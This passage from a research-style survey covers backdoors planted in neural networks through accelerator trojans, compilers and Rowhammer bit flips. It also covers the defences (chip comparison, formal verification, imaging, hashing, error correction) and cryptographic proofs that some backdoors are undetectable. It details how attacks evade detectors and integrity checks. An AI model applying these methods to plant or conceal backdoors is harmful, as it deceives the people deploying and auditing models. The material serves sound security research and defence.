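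In software, changing seven weights was enough for a 90% attack success rate, but the quantized model on the accelerator needed more changes. The success rate there was 78% with 30 changes and levelled off near 83% from about 40. The researchers chose 30 as the best compromise. With 30 changes, the backdoor added 0.24% to the accelerator's circuitry and caused no delay.

Without a backdoor, the model's accuracy on ordinary images fell from 97.4% to 94.5% after quantization. The backdoored versions stayed at about 94%, so quantization caused nearly all of the loss. A developer who expected such a loss would see nothing unusual.

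Warnecke and colleagues describe the 30 weights as 0.069% of the model's parameters. This appears to be a share of the final layer, which has about 44,000 weights (1,024 inputs for each of 43 kinds of sign). The whole network has more than 14 million, so the attack changes an even smaller share of the model than they report. It is also less reliable than backdoors planted through training data, since the car would still correctly read about one in five stop signs that carry the trigger.

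The backdoor can still work after modest changes to the model. When the researchers trained the original model for up to 20 more rounds, inserting the backdoor after each one, the success rate remained high. The trojan as built recognises only the original model, but they suggest a looser comparison could let it recognise updated versions.

This laboratory demonstration leaves out the hardest step, which is secretly loading the replacement weights after the chip is made. The researchers loaded them by giving the FPGA a new configuration file. Anyone who can do that to an FPGA in use could add the whole trojan at the same time, without tampering with the design beforehand. An ordinary chip's circuits are fixed, so the attacker would need a hidden way to write to the trojan's memory. Warnecke and colleagues argue that the attack carries over easily to such chips, including Google's, but they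 did not make one.

The attacker therefore needs access to the design or the factory before production and to the working device afterwards. Different people could provide the two kinds of access, and the researchers consider the attack realistic for states and multinational corporations. Someone with access to the device might find it simpler to overwrite the model, as in subnet replacement, but checks on the model's file and memory would not reveal the trojan. An attacker could also put the same chip in every car of a fleet and load the backdoor into only a few.

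### Splitting the backdoor between model and chip

Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025), in *HAMLOCK*, deal with the timing problem by assuming that the manufacturer has the model before building the chip. They consider small devices that need custom accelerators, and exclude ordinary processors and GPUs. A customer either downloads a model that the attacker has prepared or trains a clean one, then sends it to a dishonest manufacturer. If the model is clean, the manufacturer alters it and builds the chip.

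The change to the model makes one neuron produce an unusually high value when the trigger is present. That value doesn't affect the rest of the network, so the model still gives the right answer. On the chip, one small circuit reads a few bits of the neuron's output, and another raises the score of the attacker's class when those bits indicate a high value. The altered model is harmless on an unmodified chip, and the altered chip doesn't affect an unmodified model unless that neuron's output happens to be just as high.

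A more elaborate version uses three neurons in different layers and requires high values from all of them. This makes the backdoor harder to spot by inspecting individual neurons, but less reliable. The trigger in both versions is a 3×3-pixel square.

| Network and images | Neurons watched | Loss of clean accuracy (percentage points) | Attack success, honest chip | Attack success, altered chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
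| LeNet, MNIST | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1% | 100% |
| LeNet, MNIST | 3 | 0 | 0.1% | 100% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2% | 100% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 3 | 0.2 | 0.2% | 97.0% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1 | 2.6 | 0.1% | 100% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 3 | 2.8 | 0.1% | 93.0% |

The chip can combine trigger conditions with little overhead. In one test, the backdoor required two patches in different corners of the image, and the attack success rate was 0% with either patch alone and 100% with both. A counter could also keep the backdoor inactive until the device had processed a set number of images.

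Amgain and colleagues compared HAMLOCK with DFBA, an earlier attack that puts the complete backdoor in the weights. They ran four detectors that try to tell triggered images from clean ones. Each score below is the probability that a detector rates a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | Where the researchers tested HAMLOCK | Score against HAMLOCK | Score against DFBA |
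|---|---|---|---|
| IBD-PSC | Model alone | 0.47–0.50 | 0.98–1.00 |
| TED | Model alone | 0.47–0.51 | 0.89–0.99 |
| STRIP | Model on the altered chip | 0.45–0.52 | 0.48–0.63 |
| BBCaL | Model on the altered chip | 0.37–0.60 | 0.40–0.50 |

The scores for IBD-PSC and TED show that splitting the backdoor lets the model pass inspection before deployment. As with the backdoors that only compilation activates, the scores aren't evidence of a flaw in the detectors, because the model they examined had no active backdoor. STRIP and BBCaL failed against a working backdoor, which matters more to a buyer. But they did little better against DFBA, so their failure may have more to do with the detectors than with HAMLOCK. IBD-PSC and TED need access to the model's internals, which the researchers consider practically impossible on a finished chip.

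Further training or pruning of the model hardly affects HAMLOCK. The attack still succeeded 100% of the time when it used one neuron and at least 89.5% of the time when it used three. On its own, the model gives no wrong answers when the trigger is present, so training has none to correct.

Amgain and colleagues ran no hardware detection tests, although their abstract calls the trojan undetectable in hardware. They designed the circuits and used standard tools to estimate their size and power, without manufacturing a chip. The additions took up at most 0.1% of the area. Power rose by 0.05% or less on two of the three accelerators, but by up to 3.4% on the smallest. They argue that ordinary variation between chips would hide such differences. They also acknowledge that no incidents of this kind have been widely observed in deep-learning accelerators.

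### Comparing a chip with a trusted one

The traditional way to find a trojan is to measure a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions and compare them with those of a "golden" chip, one known to contain no malicious changes. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) reports that such measurements could typically detect trojans as small as a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the design. By that standard, most of these trojans are not small enough to escape detection through size alone. The circuit that Warnecke and colleagues added is about one part in 400 of the design. The one-neuron HAMLOCK circuit is about one part in 1,300 of the VGG-16 accelerator and one in 2,200 of the LeNet accelerator. It is clearly too small to detect only on the ResNet-18 accelerator, where it is one part in 40,000.

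The greater obstacle is finding a trusted chip. If a factory altered only some batches, an unaltered chip might exist for comparison. But if a block supplier or the design house inserted the trojan, every chip contains it. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025) adds that noise makes the measurements less sensitive and that they show only roughly where on the chip a difference arises.

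*Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) tries to do without the reference by looking for statistically separate groups within the electromagnetic signals of a single chip. This suits trojans that become active during the measurement, but the hidden memory in Warnecke and colleagues' attack would still be empty when a buyer tested a new chip.

*COVERT* (2026) describes a test for buyers of off-the-shelf chips, who have neither a trusted reference nor access to the design. The test tries to activate trojans through rare events inside the processor. Testers probably could not set off an accelerator backdoor this way, because they would have to happen to produce the attacker's trigger.

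### Proving that a design is clean

Formal verification proves mathematically that a circuit has some property for every possible input. The most direct version proves that a design behaves exactly like a trusted one, so it again requires a trusted design. *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues, 2023) compares a design with itself instead. The method applies to accelerators whose answer to one input should not depend on earlier inputs. A program checks whether two copies of the design, given the same input after any two histories, can ever behave differently. If they can, something in the circuit depends on the past, and the program shows an engineer where.

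This method is designed to detect trojans that count images. The program can start one copy's counter at zero and the other's one step before activation, so the same image produces different scores. In the accelerators on Trust-Hub, a public collection of test cases, the method found every trojan whose trigger builds up over time.

The basic HAMLOCK circuit would probably pass, however, because its response depends only on a pattern within the current image, not on earlier inputs. Duque Antón and colleagues leave such triggers to other methods. It is harder to judge whether the trojan with the hidden memory would pass. An accelerator without a trojan also stores weights, so an engineer would have to set the program to assume the same weights in both copies. A hidden memory that nobody had listed could then still differ between the copies and expose the trojan, but nobody appears to have tried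 this.

The method requires the design's source, which suppliers of circuit blocks prefer to keep secret. *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2026) proposes a way for a supplier to prove to a buyer that a block is correct without revealing the design. *BlindMarket* (2026) proposes a private check between supplier and buyer that doesn't need a trusted third party. Both still need an exact statement of what the block should do.

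*Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* lists writing such statements among the main burdens of formal verification, along with computation that grows rapidly with circuit size. A proof about the design also does not cover changes the factory makes afterwards.

### Photographing the circuits

Inspectors can check the factory's work by grinding or etching a chip down, photographing it with an electron microscope, and comparing the images with the layout. This destroys the chip, so they can examine only samples and must assume that the rest are the same.

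Warnecke and colleagues consider the method infeasible for detecting their attack, because inspectors without the original design would have to reconstruct an unknown circuit and work out which parts were malicious. The task is easier for a design house that has an honest layout and wants to check whether the factory followed it. In 2023, Puschner and colleagues tested this kind of check on four real chips with feature sizes from 90 down to 28 nanometres. According to Dorschel and colleagues, the inspection missed altered parts only on the 28-nanometre chip. It was unclear whether better microscopes would have helped.

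Dorschel and colleagues went back to the same images. Designers assemble chips from a library of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform a simple function. In the images, a cell shows up as a pattern of bright dots, called vias, which are vertical metal connections. The researchers averaged up to 50 images of each type of cell to remove noise, then scored pairs of cells of equal width:

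similarity = vias that match ÷ all vias in both cells.

Two cells that have 16 vias in total, 12 of which match, score 0.75. On the 28-nanometre chip, five pairs of cells with different functions scored 1 because their via patterns were identical. Most of the similar pairs had opposite functions, such as a cell that passes a signal on unchanged and one that reverses it. A better microscope would not tell identical via patterns apart, but more expensive techniques that show the chemical treatment of the silicon might distinguish some of the cells.

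To show what an attacker could do with such pairs, the researchers altered the design of a small processor but did not manufacture it. Swapping two cells in the 28-nanometre version made the processor treat every program as fully privileged.

A designer can remedy this in advance by banning the nine types of cell involved. The ban increased the processor's area by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker at the factory could still insert the banned cells, but each would look different from the cell it replaced. The new scoring method also detected every alteration in the 2023 chips, but it produced many more false alarms on one of them.

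These results cover only swapped cells. A factory that added a hidden memory or HAMLOCK's circuits would have to change the layout more visibly, so comparing images of the chip with the layout should reveal the change, though nobody has tested this on an accelerator. Today's data-centre GPUs have features far smaller than 28 nanometres, and Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to become harder to tell apart as features shrink. The comparison can't detect a trojan that was already in the design, because the images will match the layout.

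### Keeping trojans out or making them useless

Designers can try to leave no room on the chip for a factory to add anything. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* reports a contest in which four teams, with 23 chip designers in all, hardened layouts for a 7-nanometre process, and three experts tried to insert trojans into them. Even the best layouts had some weaknesses the attackers could exploit.

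Another option is to accept that the chip may contain a trojan and try to stop it from working. Warnecke and colleagues suggest, but did not test, shuffling the order in which software sends weights to the accelerator so that the trojan can't identify the ones to replace. The software that controls the order would have to be trustworthy and keep the order unpredictable. Shuffling would block the substitution but not reveal the trojan. It might also disrupt HAMLOCK on a general-purpose accelerator, where the attacker has to route particular neurons to the altered circuits, but the HAMLOCK attacker is assumed to control the compiler as well.

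Publishing a design allows outsiders to look for problems. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated workflow, based on language models, that examined one module of NVDLA, Nvidia's public accelerator design. The workflow wrote its own tests and sent 31 requests to the module, which accepted all of them without checking whether the sender had permission. This is a missing safeguard rather than a trojan, and it may be harmless if another part of the chip does the checking. The result shows that outsiders with the source can now automate part of the review.

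The opposite policy is to keep the design secret, restrict access to the files, and vet employees, tools and suppliers. Warnecke and colleagues point out that under either policy a factory could replace the finished design with an altered one, so security-critical uses also require a trusted factory. They cite public subsidies for domestic chip-making in Europe and the United States as a response to this concern. Employees of a domestic factory could still be bribed, and Dorschel and colleagues note that one person with access to the files could swap cells alone. They recommend protecting layouts against alteration in transit, limiting access and logging every change before paying for inspection.

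Most buyers of accelerators can't choose the factory or inspect the design, so they have to watch how the chip behaves. In Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, a HAMLOCK co-author recommends monitoring the model's internal behaviour as it runs, as well as checking the manufactured silicon. Warnecke and colleagues agree that monitoring may help, and suggest also comparing many of the chip's outputs with those of the same quantized model run in software. They warn that monitoring takes considerable extra computation, which defeats the purpose of buying an accelerator.

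## Weights altered in memory while the model runs

A running model's weights can sit in memory for weeks, and an attacker can change them there without a hardware trojan, a malicious compiler or write access to any file. The technique, called Rowhammer, exploits a weakness in ordinary memory chips, which store each bit as a small electric charge in a cell and arrange the cells in rows. The charge leaks away, so the chip restores every row many times a second. Each access to a row slightly speeds up the leak in neighbouring rows. If a program accesses the same row often enough before the chip restores its neighbours, a cell in one of them can lose so much charge that its bit flips. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports that this took at least 12,300 accesses within a few hundredths of a second on one GPU.

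The attacker's program only reads rows it is allowed to use, so the attack works even though operating systems stop one program from writing to another's memory. The attack is difficult mainly because the cells that can flip are scattered unpredictably and differ from chip to chip. Manufacturers have also added circuits that refresh rows early when neighbouring rows are heavily used, though researchers have repeatedly found ways around them.

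### What one flipped bit does to a weight

The value of a 32-bit floating-point weight is

(−1)<sup>sign</sup> × 2<sup>exponent − 127</sup> × (1 + fraction).

For 0.75, the sign is 0, the exponent is 126 and the fraction is 0.5, which gives 2<sup>−1</sup> × 1.5. The effect of a flip depends on which bit it hits:

| Flipped bit | Exponent afterwards | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 01111110 (126) | −0.75 |
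| Second bit of the fraction | 01111110 (126) | 0.875 |
| Lowest bit of the exponent | 01111111 (127) | 1.5 |
| Highest bit of the exponent | 11111110 (254) | about 2.55 × 10<sup>38</sup> |

Quantization limits how much a single bit flip can change a weight. For an 8-bit weight with a scale of 0.005, as in the earlier example, the change is at most 128 × 0.005 = 0.64.

GPUHammer was the first attack to flip bits in the memory of a separate graphics card, an Nvidia A6000. Lin and colleagues found eight cells that would flip and used four of them against five ImageNet classifiers with 16-bit weights. Two of the flips changed the highest exponent bit, multiplying a typical weight by 65,536. In the worst of 50 attempts per model, one such flip reduced average accuracy from 71.3% to 0.1%. The other two changed the fraction and had almost no effect. The attacker and victim have to take turns running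 programs on the same GPU, and error correction has to be off. This attack is sabotage rather than a backdoor, since the model fails on almost every input and its owner would soon notice.

### Backdoors from flipped bits

A backdoor requires a subtler change. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) were the first to plant one with Rowhammer on real hardware, in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) showed in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* that a single bit flip can be enough.

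The OneFlip attack moderately enlarges one weight in the final layer, for example from 0.75 to 1.5. On an ordinary image, the value that this weight multiplies might be 0.1, so the change adds only 0.075 to the score of the attacker's class. The trigger is a pattern computed to raise that value to, say, 10. The weight then contributes 15 to the score, which is usually enough to make the model choose the attacker's class.

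| Network and images | Accuracy before the flip | Loss of clean accuracy (percentage points) | Attack success rate | Success of the trigger without the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 87.5% | 0.01 | 99.96% | 14.3% |
| VGG-16, traffic signs | 90.9% | 0.16 | 99.35% | 4.6% |
| PreAct-ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 75.0% | 0.05 | 99.93% | 1.4% |
| Vision Transformer, ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.003 | 99.33% | 0.7% |

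The attacker needs a copy of the model, about a thousand clean images and a program running on the same machine as the target model. This attack was on models with 32-bit weights. For quantized models, *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li et al., 2025) reports an average success rate of 98.9% from flipping one bit.

In practice, hammering often flips other bits too. In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated OneFlip on three ordinary memory modules and counted every flip. A VGG-16 network's clean accuracy fell from 93% to 75%, 53% and 67% on the three modules, and the attack succeeded 70% to 86% of the time. The test may be harsh on OneFlip, because the researchers hammered as hard as they did for their own attack, which uses the extra flips.

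ROBBIN designs the backdoor around all the flips that a particular memory module will produce. The attacker needs an ordinary user account on the victim's machine, a copy of the model, and time beforehand to learn which cells flip. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was close to 90% on all three modules. With 8-bit weights, a ResNet-20 took 70 to 86 flips, and its accuracy fell from 90.7% to an average of 85.4%. A VGG-16 took 201 to 434 flips, and its accuracy fell from 93.6% to about 91.4%. The accuracy of the 32-bit versions fell from 90.2% and 93.3% but stayed at about 85% or higher.

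Much of ROBBIN's success comes from its trigger, a computed patch that covers about a tenth of the image. On an unaltered ResNet-20, the patch produced the attacker's answer 62% of the time at 8 bits and 49% at 32 bits. Flipping bits raised these figures to 95% and 90%. OneFlip's triggers do far less by themselves, so its results are better evidence that changing the weights creates the backdoor.

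Wang, Roy and Fei (2026), in *BridgeHammer*, extended ROBBIN's method to processors that have a GPU on the same chip. The CPU and this integrated GPU share main memory, so a program on the CPU can alter weights that the GPU is about to use. They tested three networks on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Weights | Flips | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 8-bit | 70 | 90.5% | 82.8% | 89.7% |
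| VGG-16 | 8-bit | 319 | 92.0% | 91.5% | 90.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 8-bit | 1,513 | 90.9% | 87.3% | 84.4% |
| ResNet-20 | 32-bit | 359 | 91.3% | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| VGG-16 | 32-bit | 496 | 93.3% | 85.9% | 90.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 32-bit | 1,701 | 96.1% | 85.1% | 88.7% |

The average loss of six points is large enough for an owner to notice by testing the running copy. BridgeHammer also requires more access than the other attacks. The attacker must know the model and the software that serves it, track the victim program's progress, and pause it twice while it loads the model. Linux normally lets a program pause only programs that belong to the same user, so this attacker starts with more privileges than a stranger who rents time on the same computer.

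### Why a check at loading comes too early

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one bit of the file changes. Before loading a model, a careful operator computes the hash of the weights file and compares it with the one the developer published. A matching hash or a valid signature is good evidence that the right weights went into memory, but no evidence that they are still there later. If the weights are altered in memory, the file on disk stays intact and would pass the check again, as it would if malicious software had substituted the weights during loading.

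An auditor who scans a freshly loaded copy of the model afterwards can also miss the attack. Roy and colleagues point out that reloading the model from disk restores the clean weights and removes all trace of the backdoor. But Li and colleagues note that if the flip happens near the end of training, the developer would save the altered weight, and the published hash would match a file that already contains the backdoor.

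Even a perfect check of the weights would miss changes to other data the model relies on. Programs that serve language models often store and reuse intermediate results for text that many prompts share. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) examines bit flips in these stored results. It proposes hashing each block of results when the program stores it, checking the hash at every reuse, and recomputing any block that has changed.

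### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let the hardware detect and repair flips. On Nvidia's workstation GPUs, it can repair one flipped bit in every 16 bytes and detect two. The extra bits take up about 6% of the memory, and Lin and colleagues measured a slowdown of 3% to 10% in machine learning programs. Error correction would have stopped their attack, and it would also repair OneFlip's single flip.

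Error-correcting memory would probably stop ROBBIN and BridgeHammer as well, though neither paper tests this. ROBBIN's largest 8-bit attack flipped 434 bits across 22 pages of 4,096 bytes each, or about 20 per page. If the flips were spread at random, about 96% would be the only one in their eight-byte word, the unit that main memory usually protects. The hardware would correct those and detect most of the others.

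Nvidia recommends error correction as the main defence against Rowhammer, but a stronger attack has since defeated it. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) caused about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on an A6000 with error correction off, compared with 16 in the GPUHammer experiment. At that density, several flips sometimes land in the same 16 bytes. With error correction on, the researchers caused 94 double errors and one triple error in the four sections of memory they attacked. Each double error crashed the GPU, about once an hour. The GPU treated the triple error as a single-bit error, changed a fourth bit and continued with the wrong data.

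These errors are too rare to plant a backdoor in a chosen weight. The researchers instead corrupted the tables that control which memory a program can reach, and used this to gain administrator rights over the whole computer. Preparation took four days and the attack took minutes. An attacker with those rights could overwrite the weights directly.

Lin and colleagues' attack worked on all four workstation GPUs they report results for, although they could test it with error correction on only one. They found no flips on the newer graphics cards they tried, or on GPUs with high-bandwidth memory, which data-centre chips such as the A100 and H100 use. Stronger error correction and memory that counts accesses to each row would help but require new hardware. Meanwhile, an operator can watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, though the GPU's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

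### Checking the weights again

The operator can also hash the weights in memory. Wang and colleagues did this after loading the model and just before its first use, which is late enough to catch BridgeHammer. The check took 2.4 milliseconds for the 8-bit ResNet-20 and 206 milliseconds for the 8-bit ResNet-50, which occupies 24.3 MiB. At that rate, checking a 100 GB language model would take more than 13 minutes. The check runs only once, so it would miss flips made later.

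Repeating the check on a large model requires a faster method. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, propose computing the hashes on the GPU, which can process many blocks of weights at once. They expect this to cut the time for 100 GB from minutes to seconds. Usually, the CPU checks the weights before copying them to the GPU, and an attacker can alter them in between. Hashing on the GPU removes this gap. However, the check uses GPU time and memory bandwidth that the model also needs. Even at three terabytes a second, among the fastest memory speeds available, reading 100 GB takes a thirtieth of a second.

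Repeated checks would detect the altered weights in OneFlip, GPUHammer, ROBBIN and BridgeHammer, but only at the next check. An attacker who needs one wrong answer, such as an approved payment, may already have it by then. *LM-Fix* (2025) checks a language model's computations against stored reference values and restores the model after an error. It argues that longer intervals between checks can be safe because Rowhammer is slow, citing an experiment that needed about 30 hours per section of GPU memory. GPUThor has since cut the search for a flip that gives control of an A6000 from about 20 hours to less than a minute. An attacker can also search in advance and make the flip just after a check. An attacker with administrator rights, as in GPUThor, could disable the checks.

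Another approach, *Rotated Robustness* (2026), makes bit flips less harmful by storing a language model's weights in a transformed form and applying a matching transformation to the data as the model runs. On an H200 GPU, this slowed prompt processing by 5% to 14% and text generation by up to 10%.

### Isolation from other users

Every attack described here requires the attacker to run a program on the victim's machine. Lin and colleagues explain that two existing Nvidia features prevent one customer from using GPUHammer against another. One divides the GPU's memory so that customers never share the same section, and the other reserves whole GPUs for one customer. However, other customers can't use the reserved capacity when it is idle. Neither feature would stop OneFlip, ROBBIN or BridgeHammer, which attack the computer's main memory. Stopping those attacks requires keeping untrusted programs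 off the whole machine.

If the machine has to be shared, the operator can keep the weights out of memory pages that are known to flip. When Roy and colleagues tested this on one module, ROBBIN did no better than its trigger alone. But the vulnerable pages made up 7%, 37% and 61% of the memory on their three modules, which would leave only 39% of the worst module for weights.

Reserving a machine keeps out other customers, but not malicious software that the person reserving it installs by mistake. PyTorch users installed the malicious package torchtriton this way, and a similar package could hammer the memory from inside a reserved machine.

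## Why a check at one stage misses a backdoor added at another

A hash check at loading misses a bit that an attacker flips an hour later, and a scan of the released weights misses ImpNet. Both checks fail because they run before the attacker changes the model.

### The argument, premise by premise

Write the pipeline as a chain of artefacts A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, each made from the one before. A₀ is the collected data, and Aₙ is the running system, including the chip and the contents of its memory. Each step uses a tool, some settings and sometimes random numbers. Now make three assumptions:

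1. The attacker changes only step *k*, which produces Aₖ. An honest run and a tampered run therefore share every artefact before Aₖ.
2. The defender tests a single artefact, Aⱼ, and sees nothing else.
3. Aⱼ comes before the attacker's step, so *j* < *k*.

The test then receives the same file in both runs, so it has the same chance of raising an alarm:

P(alarm | tampered run) = P(alarm | honest run).

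Tampered and honest models do not differ at this point, so a test that caught 90% of tampered models would also reject 90% of honest ones. A better test or a faster computer would not help.

The result assumes that the defender tests Aⱼ alone, so it doesn't cover a defender who compares two artefacts or examines the tool that turns one into the other. An attacker who acts at two stages may also leave a trace at the earlier one. HAMLOCK, for example, needs a prepared neuron in the model as well as an altered chip.

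After step *k* the position is different. If the backdoor works, the running system must differ from the honest one, since two identical systems would treat a triggered input identically. Evidence therefore exists somewhere in Aₙ, but finding it may cost too much. ImpNet's two triggers show how widely the cost can vary. Suppose a defender knows the style of the trigger and can query the compiled model a million times, trying a different pattern each time:

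| Trigger | Possible patterns | Chance that a million queries find it |
|---|---|---|
| Text, 22 bits | 4.8 million | 21% |
| Image, 300 bits | 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>−85</sup> |

Both programs contain the backdoor, but finding it by guessing the trigger is feasible only in the program with the shorter trigger. The longer trigger is probably not much harder to find by reading the machine code, because the code that checks for it has the same structure.

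### Insertion points and observation points

Clifford and colleagues list 24 places where an attacker could insert a backdoor and 24 where a defender could look. The table below groups these into eight places for insertion and four for inspection. "Impossible" means that the honest and tampered artefacts are identical. "Hard" means that they differ but no published test finds the difference reliably, and "practical" means that a test has worked against at least the standard form of the attack. The "hard" and "practical" ratings are judgements based on the experiments described so far, and a new attack or detector could change them.

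| Where the attacker acts | Training data | Released model | Deployed file | Running device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Practical | Practical for simple patches | Hard | Hard |
| Data order | Impossible | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Architecture | Impossible | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Weights, changed by the supplier | Impossible | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Quantization tool | Impossible | Impossible | Hard | Hard |
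| Compiler | Impossible | Impossible | Hard | Hard |
| Chip | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | Hard |
| Memory | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | Practical, by repeated hashing |

The first three rows cover attacks made before or during training. Data poisoning, as in *BadNets*, adds mislabelled examples that contain the trigger, so the evidence is in the training data.

A data-ordering attack changes none of the training examples or labels. The attacker controls the sampler, the program that groups examples into batches, and chooses an order in which the updates from ordinary examples add up to roughly what poisoned ones would have produced. Inspecting the dataset therefore won't reveal the attack, though inspecting a log of the batches might. Clifford and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 45%, with results from 16% to 91%, so the method is much less dependable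 than poisoning.

An architectural backdoor is part of the network's design, so it survives retraining. An early version, which Bober-Irizar and colleagues described in 2022, caused mistakes on 89% of triggered images. It did not let the attacker choose which wrong answer the model gave, but later versions do. The backdoor adds a branch to the network that is visible in the model's description, though reviewers often miss it.

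### Detectable only where inserted?

The ImpNet paper, by Clifford and colleagues, goes further than the table and claims that some backdoors, including ImpNet, can be reliably detected only at the stage where they are inserted. It argues that removing such backdoors at any other stage is a significant challenge, but removing a backdoor is a different task from detecting it.

For the stages before insertion, the claim follows from the argument above. For the stages after, it rests on the inspection of one compiled program and on a review of existing defences, which Clifford and colleagues assessed by reasoning, without running them. Running the model twice, once with noise, as they suggest, might expose the current version of ImpNet in the deployed program. Detection is also unreliable at the insertion point, because few people read a compiler's source closely and some users have only a binary.

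The claim is also not true in general, because some backdoors are easier to detect later. The malicious adapters for quantized language models had ordinary-looking weights, but comparing the model's answers before and after quantization exposed at least 99% of the adapters.

Such conditional backdoors separate where the attacker acts, where the backdoor is stored, and where anyone can see it work, which are all the same place in a simple attack.

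| Backdoor | Where the attacker acts | Where it is stored | When it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafted weights for GGUF | Weights, before release | Released weights | After quantization |
| Patch and compiler | Weights, before release | Released weights | After compilation, on images with the patch |
| Chosen image and GPU | Weights, before release | Released weights | On the target GPU, for that image |
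| HAMLOCK | Weights and chip design | Both | On the altered chip, with the trigger |

Möller and colleagues treat a set of weights as a family of functions, one for each kind of hardware, which helps explain the third row. F(x; h) is the label that the model gives input *x* on hardware *h*. The attacker alters the weights so that F(x; h₁) ≠ F(x; h₂) for one photograph. An auditor who has only h₂ tests a function that behaves correctly. The released weights differ from unaltered ones, so detection is possible in principle, but the auditor has no unaltered copy to compare them with. Some of the attacker's changes only reorder the weights, which would have no effect in exact arithmetic.

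Behavioural tests for these backdoors work better on the deployed configuration, where the condition holds, than on the released model. "Check at the insertion point" is therefore poor advice if it means testing the released model's behaviour.

### Backdoors that cryptography hides

So far "hard" has meant that nobody has found a good test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some backdoors no efficient test exists, if certain problems in cryptography are as hard as most experts believe.

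They describe a backdoor as a pair of programs. One trains a classifier and also produces a secret key. The other uses the key to change an input slightly so that the classifier gives a different answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage. Polynomial time is the usual formal criterion for feasible computation. An advantage is negligible if it eventually shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial as the security parameter, such as key length, grows.

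The first theorem in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows that if strongly unforgeable digital signature schemes exist, an attacker can add a backdoor to the classifier from any training procedure, and testers who can only query the classifier can't detect it. Someone without the attacker's secret key also can't produce new triggered inputs after seeing old ones. Such signature schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

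The construction treats one part of the input as a message and another as a signature. If the signature is valid, the program returns the attacker's answer, and otherwise it returns the original model's. This is the same detector and switch as in ImpNet, except that each message needs its own signature and only the holder of the private key can make one. Someone who reads the program can't construct a triggered input, but they may well notice that an image classifier is checking signatures. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) applies this to image classifiers and names the computation the signatures require as the method's main drawback.

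The second theorem is about testers who have every weight and the training data, but it covers only one kind of network. A Random Fourier Features network has a single hidden layer, in which each unit computes

cos(2π(g · x + b)).

The training software draws the weights *g* from a normal distribution and the offset *b* from the interval between 0 and 1, and never adjusts them. It trains only the output layer, which classifies an input by the sign of a weighted sum of the cosines. According to the theorem, for any data distribution and any positive whole number *c*, the attacker can plant a backdoor whose trigger changes at most *d*<sup>1/*c*</sup> of an input's *d* numbers and moves the input a Euclidean distance of 2*d*<sup>1/(2*c*)</sup>. With *d* = 10,000 and *c* = 2, the trigger changes at most 100 numbers.

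The theorem rests on these conditions:

- At least one of two problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) is infeasible for quantum computers. One is to decide whether the shortest vector in a lattice is below a given length or longer than it by a polynomial factor. The other is to find a full set of independent vectors that are within a polynomial factor of the shortest possible.
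- The output layer's weights have length 1 and keep every valid input at least an inverse-polynomial distance from a tie. This makes the trigger work and plays no part in hiding it.
- *d*, 1/ε and log(1/δ) are polynomially related, where ε is the error allowed in training and δ the allowed chance of failure.

The trick is in the random weights. The attacker picks a secret vector *v* and draws each *g* so that g · v lies very close to a whole number plus a half, such as 3.5. Adding *v* to an input then changes the angle inside that cosine by 2π × 3.5 = 7π, and

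cos(θ + 7π) = −cos θ.

The attacker uses the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the source of random numbers. The backdoor reverses the sign of every unit at once, which reverses the sign of the weighted sum and makes the classifier give the opposite answer. Telling the tampered weights from ordinary random ones would require solving lattice problems.

The result has practical limits. Anyone who sees one triggered input beside its original can subtract them to recover *v*. Modern networks also adjust their first layer during training, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor could survive that. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that an outsider without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those the backdoor provides, so the backdoor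 is hidden but gives its owner no special power.

Bogdanov and colleagues construct a backdoor for deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses *n* inputs to *m* values. Even with unlimited computing power, a checker can't distinguish the backdoored weights from clean ones with an advantage of more than about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors. The secret gives its owner two different inputs that produce almost the same output, which could help someone get past a matching system. It doesn't let the attacker pick an arbitrary label.

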